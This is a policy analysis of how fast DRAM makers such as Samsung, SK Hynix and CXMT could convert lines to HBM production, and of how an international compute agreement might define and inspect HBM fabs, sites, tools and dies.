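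Much of the work can overlap because a fab adds the vias to an HBM wafer after the transistors. A wafer that enters the line today will not need a via etcher for perhaps two months, or a bonder for three months or more, so a firm in a hurry could start wafers before all its new tools were installed. While it waited, it could also order masks and base dies and practise bonding on blank silicon. The risk is that one late machine would hold up everything behind it. Tech Times' *SK hynix DRAM Capacity Roadmap Revealed* (2026) reports that suppliers have the same worry about SK Hynix's next large site, at Yongin, where a delay in one type of equipment could stall a whole phase of the building programme.

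Base dies can also delay production, because they often come from a separate logic fab. Hardwareluxx's *Samsung*, a German report from September 2026, cites an industry estimate that Samsung uses about 15,000 of its 30,000 wafers a month of 4-nanometre logic capacity for HBM4 base dies. A firm that converted a DRAM line without arranging for more base dies would be unable to assemble the additional core dies into HBM stacks.

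### Time on the line

Wu estimated in March 2024 that HBM takes more than two quarters from wafer start to final packaging, and that its production cycle is 1.5 to 2 months longer than DDR5's, so DDR5 takes at least four months. If a wafer spends about three months in the fab, as assumed earlier for a large DRAM plant, an HBM wafer needs about three more months for the via steps, thinning, stacking, testing and the waits between them.

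These figures date from when HBM3 was the mainstream product, but there seem to be no newer public ones. HBM4 has more vias and is harder to stack, so its cycle is probably no shorter. According to Verdict's *Samsung begins mass production and customer shipments of HBM4*, Samsung says that having its own packaging plants shortens its production cycles, but it gives no number.

A state in a hurry could shift output faster than the commercial pace. Wafers spend much of their time in a fab waiting for a free machine, and a plant can give chosen lots, known as "hot lots", priority at every step. A plant that made 1% of its wafers hot lots could perhaps cut their time in the fab from three months to two without much disrupting the rest. It could not do this for a large share of its wafers, because priority only helps if most lots do not have it. Hot lots also show up in the fab's software as batches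 that overtake the others, which would make a secret shift harder to hide.

A firm could save more time by storing HBM wafers that were finished up to the end of the wiring, leaving only thinning, stacking and testing. An open dash that began with these wafers could produce its first stacks in two or three months, although the state would have had to hide the wafers or persuade inspectors that they were legitimate.

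Press reports of "mass production" are a poor guide to how long a switch takes, because the term may refer to starting the first wafers or finishing the first products. When Samsung announced mass production and commercial shipments of HBM4 in February 2026, the wafers for those shipments had probably entered the fab around the middle of 2025.

### What a demanding customer adds

Commercial HBM makers also need the buyer, often Nvidia, to approve their stacks. This approval, known as qualification, can take longer than any other part of the switch. By the end of December 2025, both Samsung and SK Hynix had begun delivering paid final samples of HBM4 to Nvidia, according to TrendForce. Samsung was shipping commercial products by February. SK Hynix, the market leader, had trouble synchronising the memory's interface, and TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in June that its mass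 production had slipped to the third quarter. Samsung therefore went from final samples to shipments in about two months, while SK Hynix needed at least six.

A state making HBM for its own accelerators could drop much of this. Nvidia required HBM4 to run at 11 gigabits per second on each connection, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung touts strong HBM4 response as AI memory race sizzles*, while the industry standard is 8. A stack that managed only 8 would fail Nvidia's test but would have 73% of the bandwidth Nvidia required. The state could also shorten the reliability tests and accept that more accelerators would fail in use.

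A state could not drop the testing altogether, and it would have to fix any fault that stopped the memory from working with its processor at all. SK Hynix's interface trouble may have been such a fault, or it may have appeared only at the speeds Nvidia wanted. If the memory did not work at all, a state would also have lost the months that SK Hynix lost.

A firm can also spend less time proving the process by starting production at a poor yield and improving it along the way, as Samsung did with HBM4. TrendForce's *Samsung's HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (2026) relays a Korean newspaper's report that the yield was below 60% when mass production began in February and had reached 80% by August, a level Samsung had originally hoped to reach by the end of the year. Samsung said in February that yields were stable from the start, but a stable yield could still have been below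 60%. A government that wanted memory for a secret cluster would probably start production at 60% rather than wait six months to reach 80%.

### M10F: a packaging line converted in 2025

In 2025 SK Hynix finished converting DRAM packaging lines at its M10F building in Icheon to HBM. According to an industry insider quoted by the Korean outlet ETNews and relayed in TweakTown's *SK hynix HBM expansion*, the company brought in and replaced some of the packaging equipment, changed the materials to suit the new product, and obtained permits from the local fire department at the end of one month. It had begun mass production by the time of the report. The conversion raised SK Hynix's HBM capacity by about 10,000 wafers a month, from 120,000 to 130,000.

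The report gives no start date for the work, so M10F doesn't show how long a conversion takes. It does show that a firm can keep the building and part of the equipment when it moves a line from ordinary packaging to HBM. M10F covers only the back end of production, and the wafers it stacks must already have vias when they arrive, so SK Hynix needed spare via capacity at another fab.

SK Hynix starts about 550,000 DRAM wafers a month, according to Tech Times, so adding 10,000 was a small change for the company, but under a treaty it would be a very large diversion. *Samsung, SK hynix dramatically scaling up HBM production to meet rising demand* (Lee, 2026) quotes a KB Securities forecast that Samsung would ship 11.2 billion gigabits of HBM in 2026. Spread over 170,000 to 250,000 wafers a month, that is about 470 to 690 gigabytes a wafer, which suggests the earlier assumption of 640 is realistic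 for an established maker. At those rates, a line the size of M10F's could supply the memory for roughly 60,000 to 85,000 H100s a month.

The fire permit may be useful to inspectors, because the new materials evidently required one and a local fire department is not involved in any scheme to deceive a treaty body. A government that wanted to cheat could keep the file secret, but an inspector could at least ask for it.

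Other firms have made similar conversions. TrendForce reported in October 2025 that Micron was turning one of its fabs in Taiwan into an advanced packaging line.

### Samsung's plan for 250,000 wafers a month

In December 2025, ETNews estimated Samsung's HBM capacity at 170,000 wafers a month and reported that the company aimed to reach about 250,000 by the end of 2026. Samsung would do this by converting existing lines and expanding its newer P4 plant at Pyeongtaek, and the main investment might begin as early as January 2026. Publicly, Samsung had said only that it was reviewing a possible expansion of HBM production, according to Lee.

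It is unclear how much of the extra 80,000 was to come from conversion. Lee cites an estimate by KB Securities that P4 would add around 60,000 DRAM wafers a month through the second quarter of 2026. If Samsung used all of those for HBM, it would have to convert lines for only about 20,000 more. If it used P4 mostly for commodity DRAM, conversion would have to supply most of the increase.

Samsung's HBM business grew quickly in 2026. Its share of HBM revenue rose 12 percentage points between the first quarter and the second, according to Counterpoint figures in Asianet Newsable's *Samsung Reportedly Ramps 4nm Capacity For Memory Chips*. Kwon reports that HBM4 revenue more than tripled in the third quarter, to 60% of the company's HBM revenue, and that Samsung had already sold all the HBM it expected to make in 2027.

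Revenue is a poor measure of wafer output, however. Raising the yield from 60% to 80% gives a third more good stacks from the same wafers, and HBM4 sells for more than the product it replaces. As of late October 2026 Samsung had not confirmed reaching 250,000 wafers a month, so the figure is still a reported plan. If the company began investing in January and its HBM4 output rose sharply from the third quarter, as Hardwareluxx reports, the expansion took roughly six to nine months to show up in finished products. Some of the rise in output must have come from better yields and lines already running.

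### The shift back to ordinary memory

At almost the same time, other reports described a shift in the opposite direction at Samsung. Chee (2025), in *Samsung Considers Shifting Some HBM3 Production To General-Purpose DRAM*, relayed a Korean report in early December that the company was considering moving 30% to 40% of its HBM3 and HBM3E capacity, or up to 80,000 wafers a month, to products such as DDR5. Samsung expected an operating margin of more than 60% on general-purpose DRAM, against around 30% on HBM3E. Han and Kuo, in *Samsung shifts focus from HBM to DDR5 modules for higher profits*, described the shift as already decided.

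These figures are not quite consistent, since 40% of 170,000 wafers is 68,000, and 80,000 would have been nearly half of Samsung's HBM capacity. TweakTown's *Samsung shifts focus from HBM to DDR5 modules* gives a version that makes more sense, in which Samsung moves 30% to 40% of all its 1a DRAM capacity to the newer 1b and 1c nodes. That takes much more work than changing the masks, because a node upgrade requires new machines and months of process work. Samsung would also have no HBM design for a 1b line if it wanted to switch that line back.

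No later report confirms that Samsung completed the move. Its 2026 sales show that it did not retreat from HBM as a whole, and it may have wound down HBM3E on some lines while it built up HBM4 on others. Farooqui (2026), in *Samsung may outsource DDR5 production to make more expensive HBM*, reported in September that Samsung might outsource some DDR5 production to free capacity for HBM, the reverse of the shift reported nine months earlier.

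There is better evidence of a shift at SK Hynix. TrendForce's June bulletin says that the company redirected capacity to DDR5 and LPDDR5 when its HBM4 ran late. TrendForce's *Memory Giants Split on HBM4 Strategy* (2026) cites a Korean newspaper's different explanation, that SK Hynix slowed its HBM4 expansion because commodity DRAM had become so profitable, and cut back the conversion of some HBM3E lines to HBM4. Both explanations could be true. TrendForce lowered its forecast of SK Hynix's HBM4 shipments for the year from 4.5 billion gigabits to 4 billion. At 640 gigabytes a wafer, the difference is about 100,000 wafers, though SK Hynix may have used some of them for HBM3E.

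By July, Samsung and SK Hynix were reportedly giving their "additional or flexible" DRAM capacity to server DDR5 and similar products while keeping up the HBM volumes they had promised to customers (Wang 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*). So the established makers have some capacity that they can assign to either product as prices change.

### Idle TSV tools

Moving a line from HBM to DDR5 is easier than the reverse, because a DDR5 wafer skips the through-silicon via (TSV) steps. The maker keeps using the shared machines and leaves the TSV tools idle. Tech Times argues that HBM and standard DRAM capacity are not interchangeable, since a maker can't use TSV and stacking tools for conventional DRAM without extensive retooling. This is true of the tools, but the maker can still move wafers to DDR5 without them.

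A plant that honestly declares itself a commodity DRAM plant may therefore still have everything it needs to make HBM. Its owner may keep the HBM tools because they are expensive and HBM prices could recover. Keeping them would not prove that the plant was cheating, but it would remove the slowest part of a switch back to HBM. Unless the rules required the owner to seal or remove the tools, a former HBM plant could leave monitoring under the MIRI draft with its HBM capacity intact.

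Idle tools also become less useful for a quick restart over time. The owner may move them to another site, as Samsung and SK Hynix probably did with some of theirs when HBM4 production grew. Etchers and plating machines need cleaning and test runs after a long stop, and bonders need service engineers. The staff may have moved to other work. Restarting the tools would probably take a couple of weeks after a month idle, and could take two months or more after a year.

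### Estimates with and without the tools

The table gives estimates for a firm that already sells HBM, has a design for the right node and does not need an outside customer's approval. The times start at the decision to switch and end with the first usable stacks. The figures for time in production are based on Wu's, and the rest are judgements from the cases above.

| Part of the switch | Tools already in the plant | Tools absent, clean room ready |
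|---|---|---|
| Copying masks | A few weeks, during the tool work | A few weeks, during the tool work |
| Ordering and delivery of tools | None | 3 to 8 months |
| Installing or restarting tools | 2 to 6 weeks | 3 to 4 months |
| Proving the process | Part of the restart | 1 to 2 months |
| Passage through the fab | 2 to 3.5 months | 2 to 3.5 months |
| Thinning, stacking and test | 1.5 to 3 months | 1.5 to 3 months |
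| Total, allowing for overlap | 4 to 8 months | 9 to 18 months |

If the tools are already in place, production takes nearly all the time. The low end of the range assumes priority wafer batches (hot lots) and quick testing, while the high end assumes a slow restart followed by a normal commercial pace. A firm already running some HBM wafers on the same line would skip the restart and fall near the middle of the range.

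If the plant lacks the tools, their delivery is the most uncertain part of the timeline. A firm that could take machines from one of its other plants might not have to wait for a supplier, and Samsung has shown that it can move equipment on a large scale. Li and Chen (2026) reported in *Samsung reportedly exits 2D NAND, converts Hwaseong Line 12 to 1c DRAM* that Samsung planned to stop an old NAND flash line at Hwaseong, which made 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month, as early as March 2026. Chen (2026) reported in *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines* that it had finished the shutdown and moved the equipment by the end of July. A diversion of 1,000 wafers a month would need only a few machines of each kind, so installing them would take less time than fitting out a plant like M15X. If the firm bought new machines, the orders would show up in the equipment makers'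 order books months before the machines processed their first wafer.

If the firm also needs a new building, the switch takes two years or more. SK Hynix announced M15X in 2024 and planned its first production wafers for February 2026. It was to start work on its next packaging plant, in Cheongju, in April 2026, and the plant's wafer-level packaging line should be ready in February 2028, according to All About Industries' *SK Hynix Invests 12 Billion USD in New Packaging Plant*. Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung to break ground on Onyang HBM expansion in October* that Samsung would break ground on the expansion in October 2026 and start production there in 2029.

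When the tools are already in place, a firm needs four to eight months to make its first HBM stacks, which is long enough for wafer inspections to help. Inspectors who check the printed pattern on 100 newly started wafers a month would probably find a 1% diversion within three months, when few or none of the diverted wafers would have become stacks. Other governments would then have one to five months to act before the first stacks were ready. If inspectors checked only 25 wafers a month, their chance of finding the diversion would be at most 78% after six months, so the state might well have its first stacks before anyone noticed.

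A state that leaves the agreement and converts its plants openly must also wait four to eight months, and everyone knows when the wait began. How much HBM it can then make depends on how many wafers a month its TSV tools can process, including any tools that sat idle in plants declared as commodity DRAM.

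## How long a DRAM maker new to HBM takes

A DRAM maker that has never sold HBM needs years to switch to it, while an established HBM maker needs months. The best evidence is China's CXMT, which had large DRAM plants and foreign tools but no HBM product. It received its first HBM tools by early 2024. About two years later it was running perhaps 5,000 HBM wafers a month, and it planned to start limited production of HBM3E at the end of 2026, when most of its chips still failed.

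CXMT is an imperfect stand-in for a state that breaks a treaty. CXMT wanted to make money, and ordinary DRAM was more profitable. A determined government would care less about profit and might go faster. But CXMT bought tools from American and Japanese firms and sent samples to customers, which would both be harder for a government that had to hide its work.

### From samples to limited production

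CXMT began working on HBM before it bought the tools. Potkin and Baptista's May 2024 Reuters report, *Chinese firms make headway in producing high bandwidth memory for AI chipsets*, cites a database with almost 130 CXMT patent filings on HBM. Fourteen were published in 2022, 46 in 2023 and 69 in the first months of 2024. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so some of the work probably dates from 2020 or 2021.

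According to Nikkei Asia's *China's CXMT aims to build country's first advanced memory chips for AI*, CXMT made die stacking a priority in 2023. By early 2024 it had received some of the equipment for assembling and testing HBM. Export controls did not yet cover these tools. A chip industry executive told Nikkei Asia that CXMT was keen to get them even though its HBM technology was not ready for mass production.

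CXMT produced HBM samples quickly. By May 2024 it was showing customers chips it had made with the packaging company Tongfu Microelectronics, according to Potkin and Baptista. Chinese firms were then concentrating on HBM2, which was already several generations old. In July, DIGITIMES relayed a Korean report that CXMT was building lines in Beijing and Hefei for eight-layer HBM2.

Making HBM in quantity took much longer. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate that CXMT was using about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They checked this against the filings for CXMT's stock market listing, which indicate that ordinary DDR and LPDDR memory made up about 99% of revenue in 2025. Revenue that year was about $8.6 billion, so HBM and everything else together brought in less than $90 million.

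CXMT then aimed to mass-produce HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but missed that date. Mujtaba, in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, relays a Korean report that the company had postponed the project to the second half of the year, had placed no orders for mass production, and had only enough supplies to make samples. In June, Wang and colleagues thought it increasingly likely that CXMT would skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E.

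At the end of August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. Reuters reported in October that CXMT had sent customers two versions, a standard one and one modified to improve yield. In testing, the chips performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, CXMT was still expected in late November to start limited production by the end of the year, and no Chinese company could make HBM in volume.

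This record is poor for a company competing with SK Hynix, but it might satisfy a government trying to evade a treaty. Wang and colleagues put CXMT's overall yield on eight-high HBM3 at about 25%. At that yield, the HBM3 wafer in the earlier calculation supplies 20 stacks, enough for four H100s, so 5,000 wafers a month would supply enough memory for 20,000 accelerators. CXMT's real output was probably well below this, because the process was unstable and some of the wafers must have been trials. Even a tenth of that figure would have been 2,000 accelerators a month.

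### What slowed CXMT down

CXMT's most visible problem is low yield. At the 20% to 30% that Reuters reported, it needs roughly two to four times as many wafers as SK Hynix for the same number of good chips. It is unclear whether Reuters meant single dies or finished stacks. Wang and colleagues model the two stages separately, with 35% of dies passing the wafer test and 70% of stacks surviving assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. That falls within the Reuters range if Reuters meant finished stacks.

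HBM dies are larger than DDR5 dies, so each one is more likely to contain a defect, but this explains only a small part of the 35%. If defects fall on the wafer at random, the share of good dies is

e^(−*AD*)

where *A* is the area of a die and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. A die 1.4 times as large, the middle of Wu's range, therefore has the DDR5 yield raised to the power 1.4. If 80% of CXMT's DDR5 dies worked, size alone would reduce that to 73% for HBM. The rest of the drop has to come from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues point to the tougher demands on the memory cells and on overall performance, and the vias and the power supply through the stack probably contribute too.

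A state that will accept slow memory could recover some of these losses by putting dies that are too slow for the standard into slower stacks, though a die with a broken via would still be useless. Chinese AI chip designers may soon be buying HBM3E that performs like the previous generation. Badly made stacks would also be less reliable. Patel and colleagues report that HBM failures are already the leading cause of GPU failures in large data centres, so the state would need spare accelerators.

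Wang and colleagues call die stacking the major obstacle for CXMT, citing cracked dies, warping and bad joints, although in their model more of the loss comes at the wafer test. Stacking gets harder with height. If 70% of eight-high stacks survive their eight bonds, including the one to the base die, each bond succeeds about 95.6% of the time. At that rate, 59% of 12-high stacks would survive. A state could stop at eight layers to avoid this loss. On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix described making shorter stacks as a way to get more of them from the same capacity, according to Tom's Hardware.

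A newcomer probably could not avoid the problem by bonding whole wafers, because it couldn't pick out the good dies first, and one bad die spoils the whole column. Huawei will present an HBM design of this kind at a chip conference in February 2027, according to unwire.hk's *華為將發表客製化 HBM 論文 數據接腳是 HBM4 標準兩倍* (2026). The design joins five wafers by hybrid bonding and has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4. Huawei has not disclosed the yield or a production date. If 35% of the dies on each of five memory wafers were good, only about 0.5% of the columns would be good throughout, before any repair. If 85% were good, the figure would be 44%.

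CXMT's older process node gives it less memory per wafer but does not rule out useful HBM. Most of its output is on its G4 node, which Wang and colleagues treat as equivalent to 1z, and SK Hynix made HBM3 on 1z. A Macquarie analyst estimates that CXMT's ordinary DRAM process gives about 65% as much memory per wafer as the leading processes, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). CXMT has no EUV machines and says its next node, G5, is now in mass production without them.

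Money probably explains much of the delay. Ordinary DRAM gave CXMT more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM and much higher margins. The company planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan from its listing and spend all of it on wafer lines, DRAM upgrades and research, and its prospectus did not mention HBM. It had also paused some large investments until August 2025, according to a Korean report summarised in TrendForce's *China's NAND Giant YMTC Reportedly Moves into HBM Using TSV* (2025).

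Low margins would do little to deter a government. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.8 billion, and its three fabs can each make around 100,000 wafers a month, so a wafer brings in roughly $20,000. Diverting 1,000 wafers a month would cost about $20 million a month in lost sales, plus the cost of extra tools and processing.

Tools and skilled people are harder to replace. Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal told The Korea Times that Chinese toolmakers face "patent walls", long validation periods and strict demands for stability. TrendForce said in January 2026 that technical barriers and requirements to use domestic equipment were delaying CXMT's mass production of HBM. CXMT was able to buy many foreign tools before controls tightened. It also hired engineers who had worked at Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and at American, Korean and Taiwanese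 chip companies. A state that started under an agreement restricting transfers of tools would have less access to such tools and engineers.

A company goes through the long delay only once, while it learns, and CXMT has now been through most of it. It has designs, trained staff, tools and a process that works some of the time. If it moved more G4 wafers to HBM and had spare via tools, it would mainly have to wait for the wafers to pass through the fab and the stacking line. That would take roughly four to eight months, the same as for an established firm, though CXMT would get fewer stacks.

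### Micron and YMTC

Micron started with good DRAM but little HBM, and its lack of TSV experience held down forecasts of its HBM output in 2024. Asia Business Daily wrote that Micron had not introduced the TSV process up to HBM2. But Micron was not a complete newcomer, since it had 4% to 6% of the HBM market in 2023, according to TrendForce figures in Nikkei Asia, and all HBM needs TSVs.

Micron skipped HBM3 and went straight to HBM3E. It grew from that small share to 18% of HBM revenue in about two and a half years. Patel and colleagues attribute Micron's unexpected success to its work on TSVs and power delivery, areas where it was thought to lack experience. They add that nobody had yet verified Micron's claim of 30% lower power consumption.

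Comparing Micron with CXMT suggests that the time a maker needs to move to HBM depends heavily on how good its ordinary DRAM is. Micron's dies already worked well, so it could concentrate on vias and stacking, whereas CXMT had to learn those while still improving its DRAM. A state whose DRAM industry is as good as Micron's would probably need less time than CXMT did.

YMTC, China's leading maker of NAND flash, is approaching HBM with long experience of wafer bonding. It builds flash cells and their control circuits on separate wafers, then bonds the wafers together. Samsung licensed YMTC's bonding patents in February 2025. But YMTC had no DRAM product, and in 2024 it said that it could not mass-produce HBM.

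In September 2025, Pan and Potkin reported for Reuters that YMTC was developing TSVs and considering making DRAM in part of a third fab in Wuhan. More than a year later, according to Tom's Hardware, YMTC had a small DRAM line in its second fab, making about 5,000 wafers a month for research and testing, with no plan to mass-produce that memory. YMTC has reportedly reserved about half of the third fab's output for DRAM, and production there should start in late 2026 or 2027. Tom's Hardware found no sign that YMTC was making HBM.

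Like SK Hynix's M15 fab, YMTC's second fab is a flash plant that an agreement limited to DRAM plants would not cover. The test line's 5,000 wafers a month are only about 2.5% of the 200,000 that YMTC's two existing fabs can make, but five times the diversion in the earlier example.

Other Chinese firms are further from HBM. Fujian Jinhua makes DDR4 on an old 25-nanometre process and sells about 90% of it to Huawei. It is working on HBM2 but has not shown that it can make it. SwaySure, a Shenzhen company, is building a 28-nanometre DRAM line, but the analyst Jim Handy doubts the line could produce HBM.

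### How well outsiders followed the work

Outsiders knew that CXMT was working on HBM long before it could make much of it. Nikkei Asia reported the tool purchases nearly three years before the planned start of HBM3E production, and the patents were public from 2022. If an agreement had forbidden the work, other governments would have had time to respond. So for a newcomer as visible as CXMT, the fourth premise is false.

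Outsiders were much worse at judging when production would begin and how large it would be. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a DIGITIMES report that CXMT had started two years early. But it also noted that a company typically needs at least a year, and more likely two, to go from buying HBM tools to mass production with decent yields.

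In August 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that HBM2 would enter mass production in the first half of 2025, which had already ended. They also expected CXMT's TSV capacity to match Micron's by the end of 2025. In February 2026, Wccftech, citing the Korean outlet MK, reported that CXMT would put 20% of its capacity, about 60,000 wafers a month, into HBM3. The table compares these and other claims with later reports.

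| Date of claim | Claim | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CXMT has begun mass production of HBM2 (Tom's Hardware, from DIGITIMES) | Ordinary DRAM made up about 99% of revenue in 2025, so any HBM output was small |
| August 2025 | TSV capacity will equal Micron's by the end of 2025 (Patel and colleagues) | About 5,000 wafers a month used for HBM at that date |
| October 2025 | HBM3 in mass production in 2026, a Shanghai packaging plant by the end of 2025, HBM3E developed by 2027 (DIGITIMES) | HBM3 not in mass production by November 2026, the plant due a year late, HBM3E in small-scale production in 2026 |
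| February 2026 | 60,000 wafers a month for HBM3 (Wccftech, from MK) | Wang and colleagues expect about 30,000 for all HBM at the end of 2026 |
| April 2026 | Mass production of HBM3 unlikely in 2026 (DIGITIMES) | Correct as of November |
| June 2026 | Yield of about 25% on eight-high HBM3 (Wang and colleagues) | Reuters reported 20% to 30% for HBM3E in October |

Most of the errors came from analysts and journalists expecting large-scale production too early. The exception is HBM3E, which CXMT began making in small quantities sooner than DIGITIMES had expected. The forecast about TSV capacity is hard to judge, because Wang and colleagues estimate how many wafers CXMT used for HBM, and CXMT, which stockpiled tools, may have owned more for making TSVs than it used.

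Two other estimates look too high. If AI Frontiers meant stacks when it predicted that China would make 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, CXMT would have needed about 29,000 wafers a month all year at a 25% yield. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to reach that rate only at the end of the year. Their forecast may also be too high, because CXMT was still preparing limited production in October.

Some of the mistakes came from reports that described planned production as if it had already begun. Shilov, in *Third Chinese company begins HBM memory production for AI processors*, wrote that CXMT had been making HBM2 "for some time" and that the chip manufacturer Wuhan Xinxin (XMC) had begun to ramp up its own HBM2 in March 2024. But according to company records cited by Potkin and Baptista, XMC was due to start building its HBM line only in February 2024. The line was to handle 3,000 wafers a month.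 In November 2026, Tom's Hardware still listed it as under construction.

From the records, outsiders could learn the planned size and start date of XMC's line at about the time construction began, but not whether the line ever worked. Official documents were a poor guide in CXMT's case too. Its prospectus went through a securities regulator and contained detailed accounts, but it did not mention HBM, although Wang and colleagues estimate that HBM took up about 2% of CXMT's wafers. CXMT may have had good commercial or political reasons to leave it out, and a government breaking a treaty would have stronger reasons to do so.

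The most useful evidence came from people who dealt with CXMT. Its suppliers could see that it was ordering enough material for samples but not mass production, and its customers could test the chips. Sources in a position to know the yield gave Reuters a figure close to the one Wang and colleagues had published four months earlier, although the same industry contacts may have informed both. Foreign suppliers will know less as China makes more of its own equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese companies Naura, Maxwell and U-Preseason are developing tools to assemble HBM stacks.

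Laboratories that take chips apart depend on the maker selling them. *China Enters 2025 with Big Memory Breakthroughs* describes how TechInsights identified CXMT's G4 node by buying a retail memory module. In November 2026 a TechInsights specialist told Tom's Hardware that the firm had not yet analysed G5, which CXMT said was already in mass production. If a state sent diverted HBM straight to a secret cluster, outside laboratories would have nothing to buy.

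A product can be on the market while its HBM supplier remains publicly unknown. In March 2026 Huawei launched an accelerator card, the Atlas 350, with 112 gigabytes of HBM that it calls its own design. Huawei has no memory fab and does not say who makes the memory. Patel and colleagues named XMC as the maker of Huawei's HBM wafers in 2025 and published a satellite image of the fab, but they put its output at research scale. A year earlier, both companies had denied a reported HBM partnership, according to the South China Morning Post. The dies in the Atlas 350 could come from XMC, another Chinese plant or stockpiled foreign memory. Taking the card apart in a laboratory might show which, but not how many more stacks the maker had produced.

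## Where an agreement could draw the line

An agreement could set its limit at any of five points between a blank wafer and a finished accelerator:

- A fab rule would open every DRAM plant above a certain level of technology to inspection.
- A site rule would cover every building with machines for making TSVs or stacking dies.
- A tool rule would make owners declare those machines one by one, and seal or remove the ones they don't need.
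- A die rule would forbid undeclared wafers of a certain design, for example those with more than a set number of vias per die.
- A stack rule would have inspectors count finished HBM stacks.

The die rule best distinguishes HBM from ordinary memory, and the tool rule does the most to slow a switch, so an agreement would probably need both. American law contains definitions that could serve as rough drafts for all five. Most come from rules meant to keep China from making advanced chips, so they would need changes to suit a treaty that binds every memory maker.

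### Every advanced DRAM plant

Under a fab rule, states would declare every advanced DRAM plant and admit inspectors to it, whatever it makes. This rule follows from the broad reading of "potentially producing" in the MIRI draft.

The number of plants is manageable. Samsung (Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek in South Korea), SK Hynix (Icheon, Cheongju and Wuxi), Micron (Hiroshima, Taichung, Taoyuan and Manassas) and CXMT (Hefei and Beijing) make DRAM in volume at about 11 sites. Smaller makers such as Nanya, Winbond and Fujian Jinhua add perhaps half a dozen. This rough count, as of late 2026, leaves out plants still under construction. Some sites hold several fabs, so inspectors would have to cover perhaps 20 to 30 buildings. By comparison, the OPCW normally carries out about 240 inspections a year at ordinary chemical plants.

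Defining "advanced" is harder. From October 2022, American export rules used the half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring lines on the chip, and set the limit at 18 nanometres. A DRAM cell usually covers six squares with sides one half-pitch long, so this limit corresponds to a cell area of 6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.0019 square micrometres.

Manufacturers found ways to pack in more memory without shrinking the half-pitch, by using more compact cells or stacking dies. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, therefore replaced the half-pitch with two direct measurements in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule classed a DRAM chip as advanced if its cell was smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if it stored more than 0.288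 gigabits per square millimetre. The bureau also wanted the new test to cover HBM, which the old one had missed.

Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) changed the limits again, to a cell area of 0.0026 square micrometres and a density of 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. The 2024 limits came from a theoretical model of an 18-nanometre chip, and real chips of that generation had larger cells. By the six-squares formula, the new cell limit corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nanometres. The rule also added a third criterion, more than 3,000 TSVs per die. A chip that meets any one of the three is advanced. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), the January 2025 rule remains in effect.

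The United States could correct its definition in six weeks because it didn't need anyone's consent. If the numbers were in a treaty's main text, fixing the same mistake might take years, so they belong in an annex that a technical body can change.

The 2025 limits are low enough to cover the 1y and 1z nodes, on which SK Hynix and Samsung made HBM2E and HBM3, but they also cover nearly all modern DDR5. A fab rule would therefore only establish which plants inspectors may enter, and inspectors would still need a way to recognise a violation. The rule would also miss flash memory plants that have TSV tools, such as SK Hynix's M15.

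### Every site with via or stacking tools

A site rule would cover M15, and also packaging buildings like M10F that never process a blank wafer. It would exempt a DDR5 plant that has no via or stacking machines, so it would cost companies that make only simple memory less than a fab rule would.

American law has two definitions that an agreement could use. The US Treasury's *Advanced packaging* (2024), part of its rules on investment abroad, covers assembling chips side by side on an interposer or on top of one another, using methods such as TSVs and die or wafer bonding. The federal rules on chip subsidies (eCFR) similarly exclude chips with advanced 3D packaging from the category of "legacy" semiconductors for packaging plants.

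Both definitions are too broad for a memory agreement. They would cover stacked server memory and many processors, and the Treasury's mention of wafer bonding could extend coverage to camera chips and YMTC's flash. Many packaging companies could be affected. The January 2025 export rule named 24 approved packaging and testing companies. Some of them probably have no TSV machines, but the list includes no Chinese firms. A site rule limited to TSVs narrow enough for memory would be more practical, though it would probably still cover dozens of sites.

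An agreement would also have to define a "site". Under the 2024 export rules, exporters must treat two buildings as a single facility if one makes advanced chips and they are physically connected so that production can run across both, unless the exporter can show that the other building makes no advanced chips. A memory agreement would have to go further, because makers can send half-finished wafers between cities. It should require a declaration for every building that a DRAM wafer passes through between the first lithography step and the finished package.

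### Declaring, sealing and removing machines

Under a tool rule, owners would list each via etcher, temporary bonder and thermocompression bonder by serial number, and report new ones before installing them. They would also seal or remove machines they did not need for declared products. Inspectors could then learn about new HBM capacity before it processed any wafers.

The 2024 export rules control two kinds of via machine. One is the etcher that exposes the vias at the back of a thinned wafer. The other is the etcher that cuts the holes, if it has all of the following:

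- a design for holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide
- a variation in results of less than 2%
- an etch rate of more than 7 micrometres a minute

The Bureau of Industry and Security believes that the 10:1 ratio separates vias for advanced packaging from older kinds, but it fits HBM poorly. A hole 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep is exactly 10:1, but core dies are often thinner than 50 micrometres. For the 20-to-25-micrometre dies that Hsu expects in 16-high HBM4, a hole of the same width needs a ratio of only about 5:1. The rule is based on what a machine can do, so it covers a machine designed for 10:1 even if its owner makes shallower holes. But a toolmaker could design a machine for 6:1 that would fall outside the control and still make HBM.

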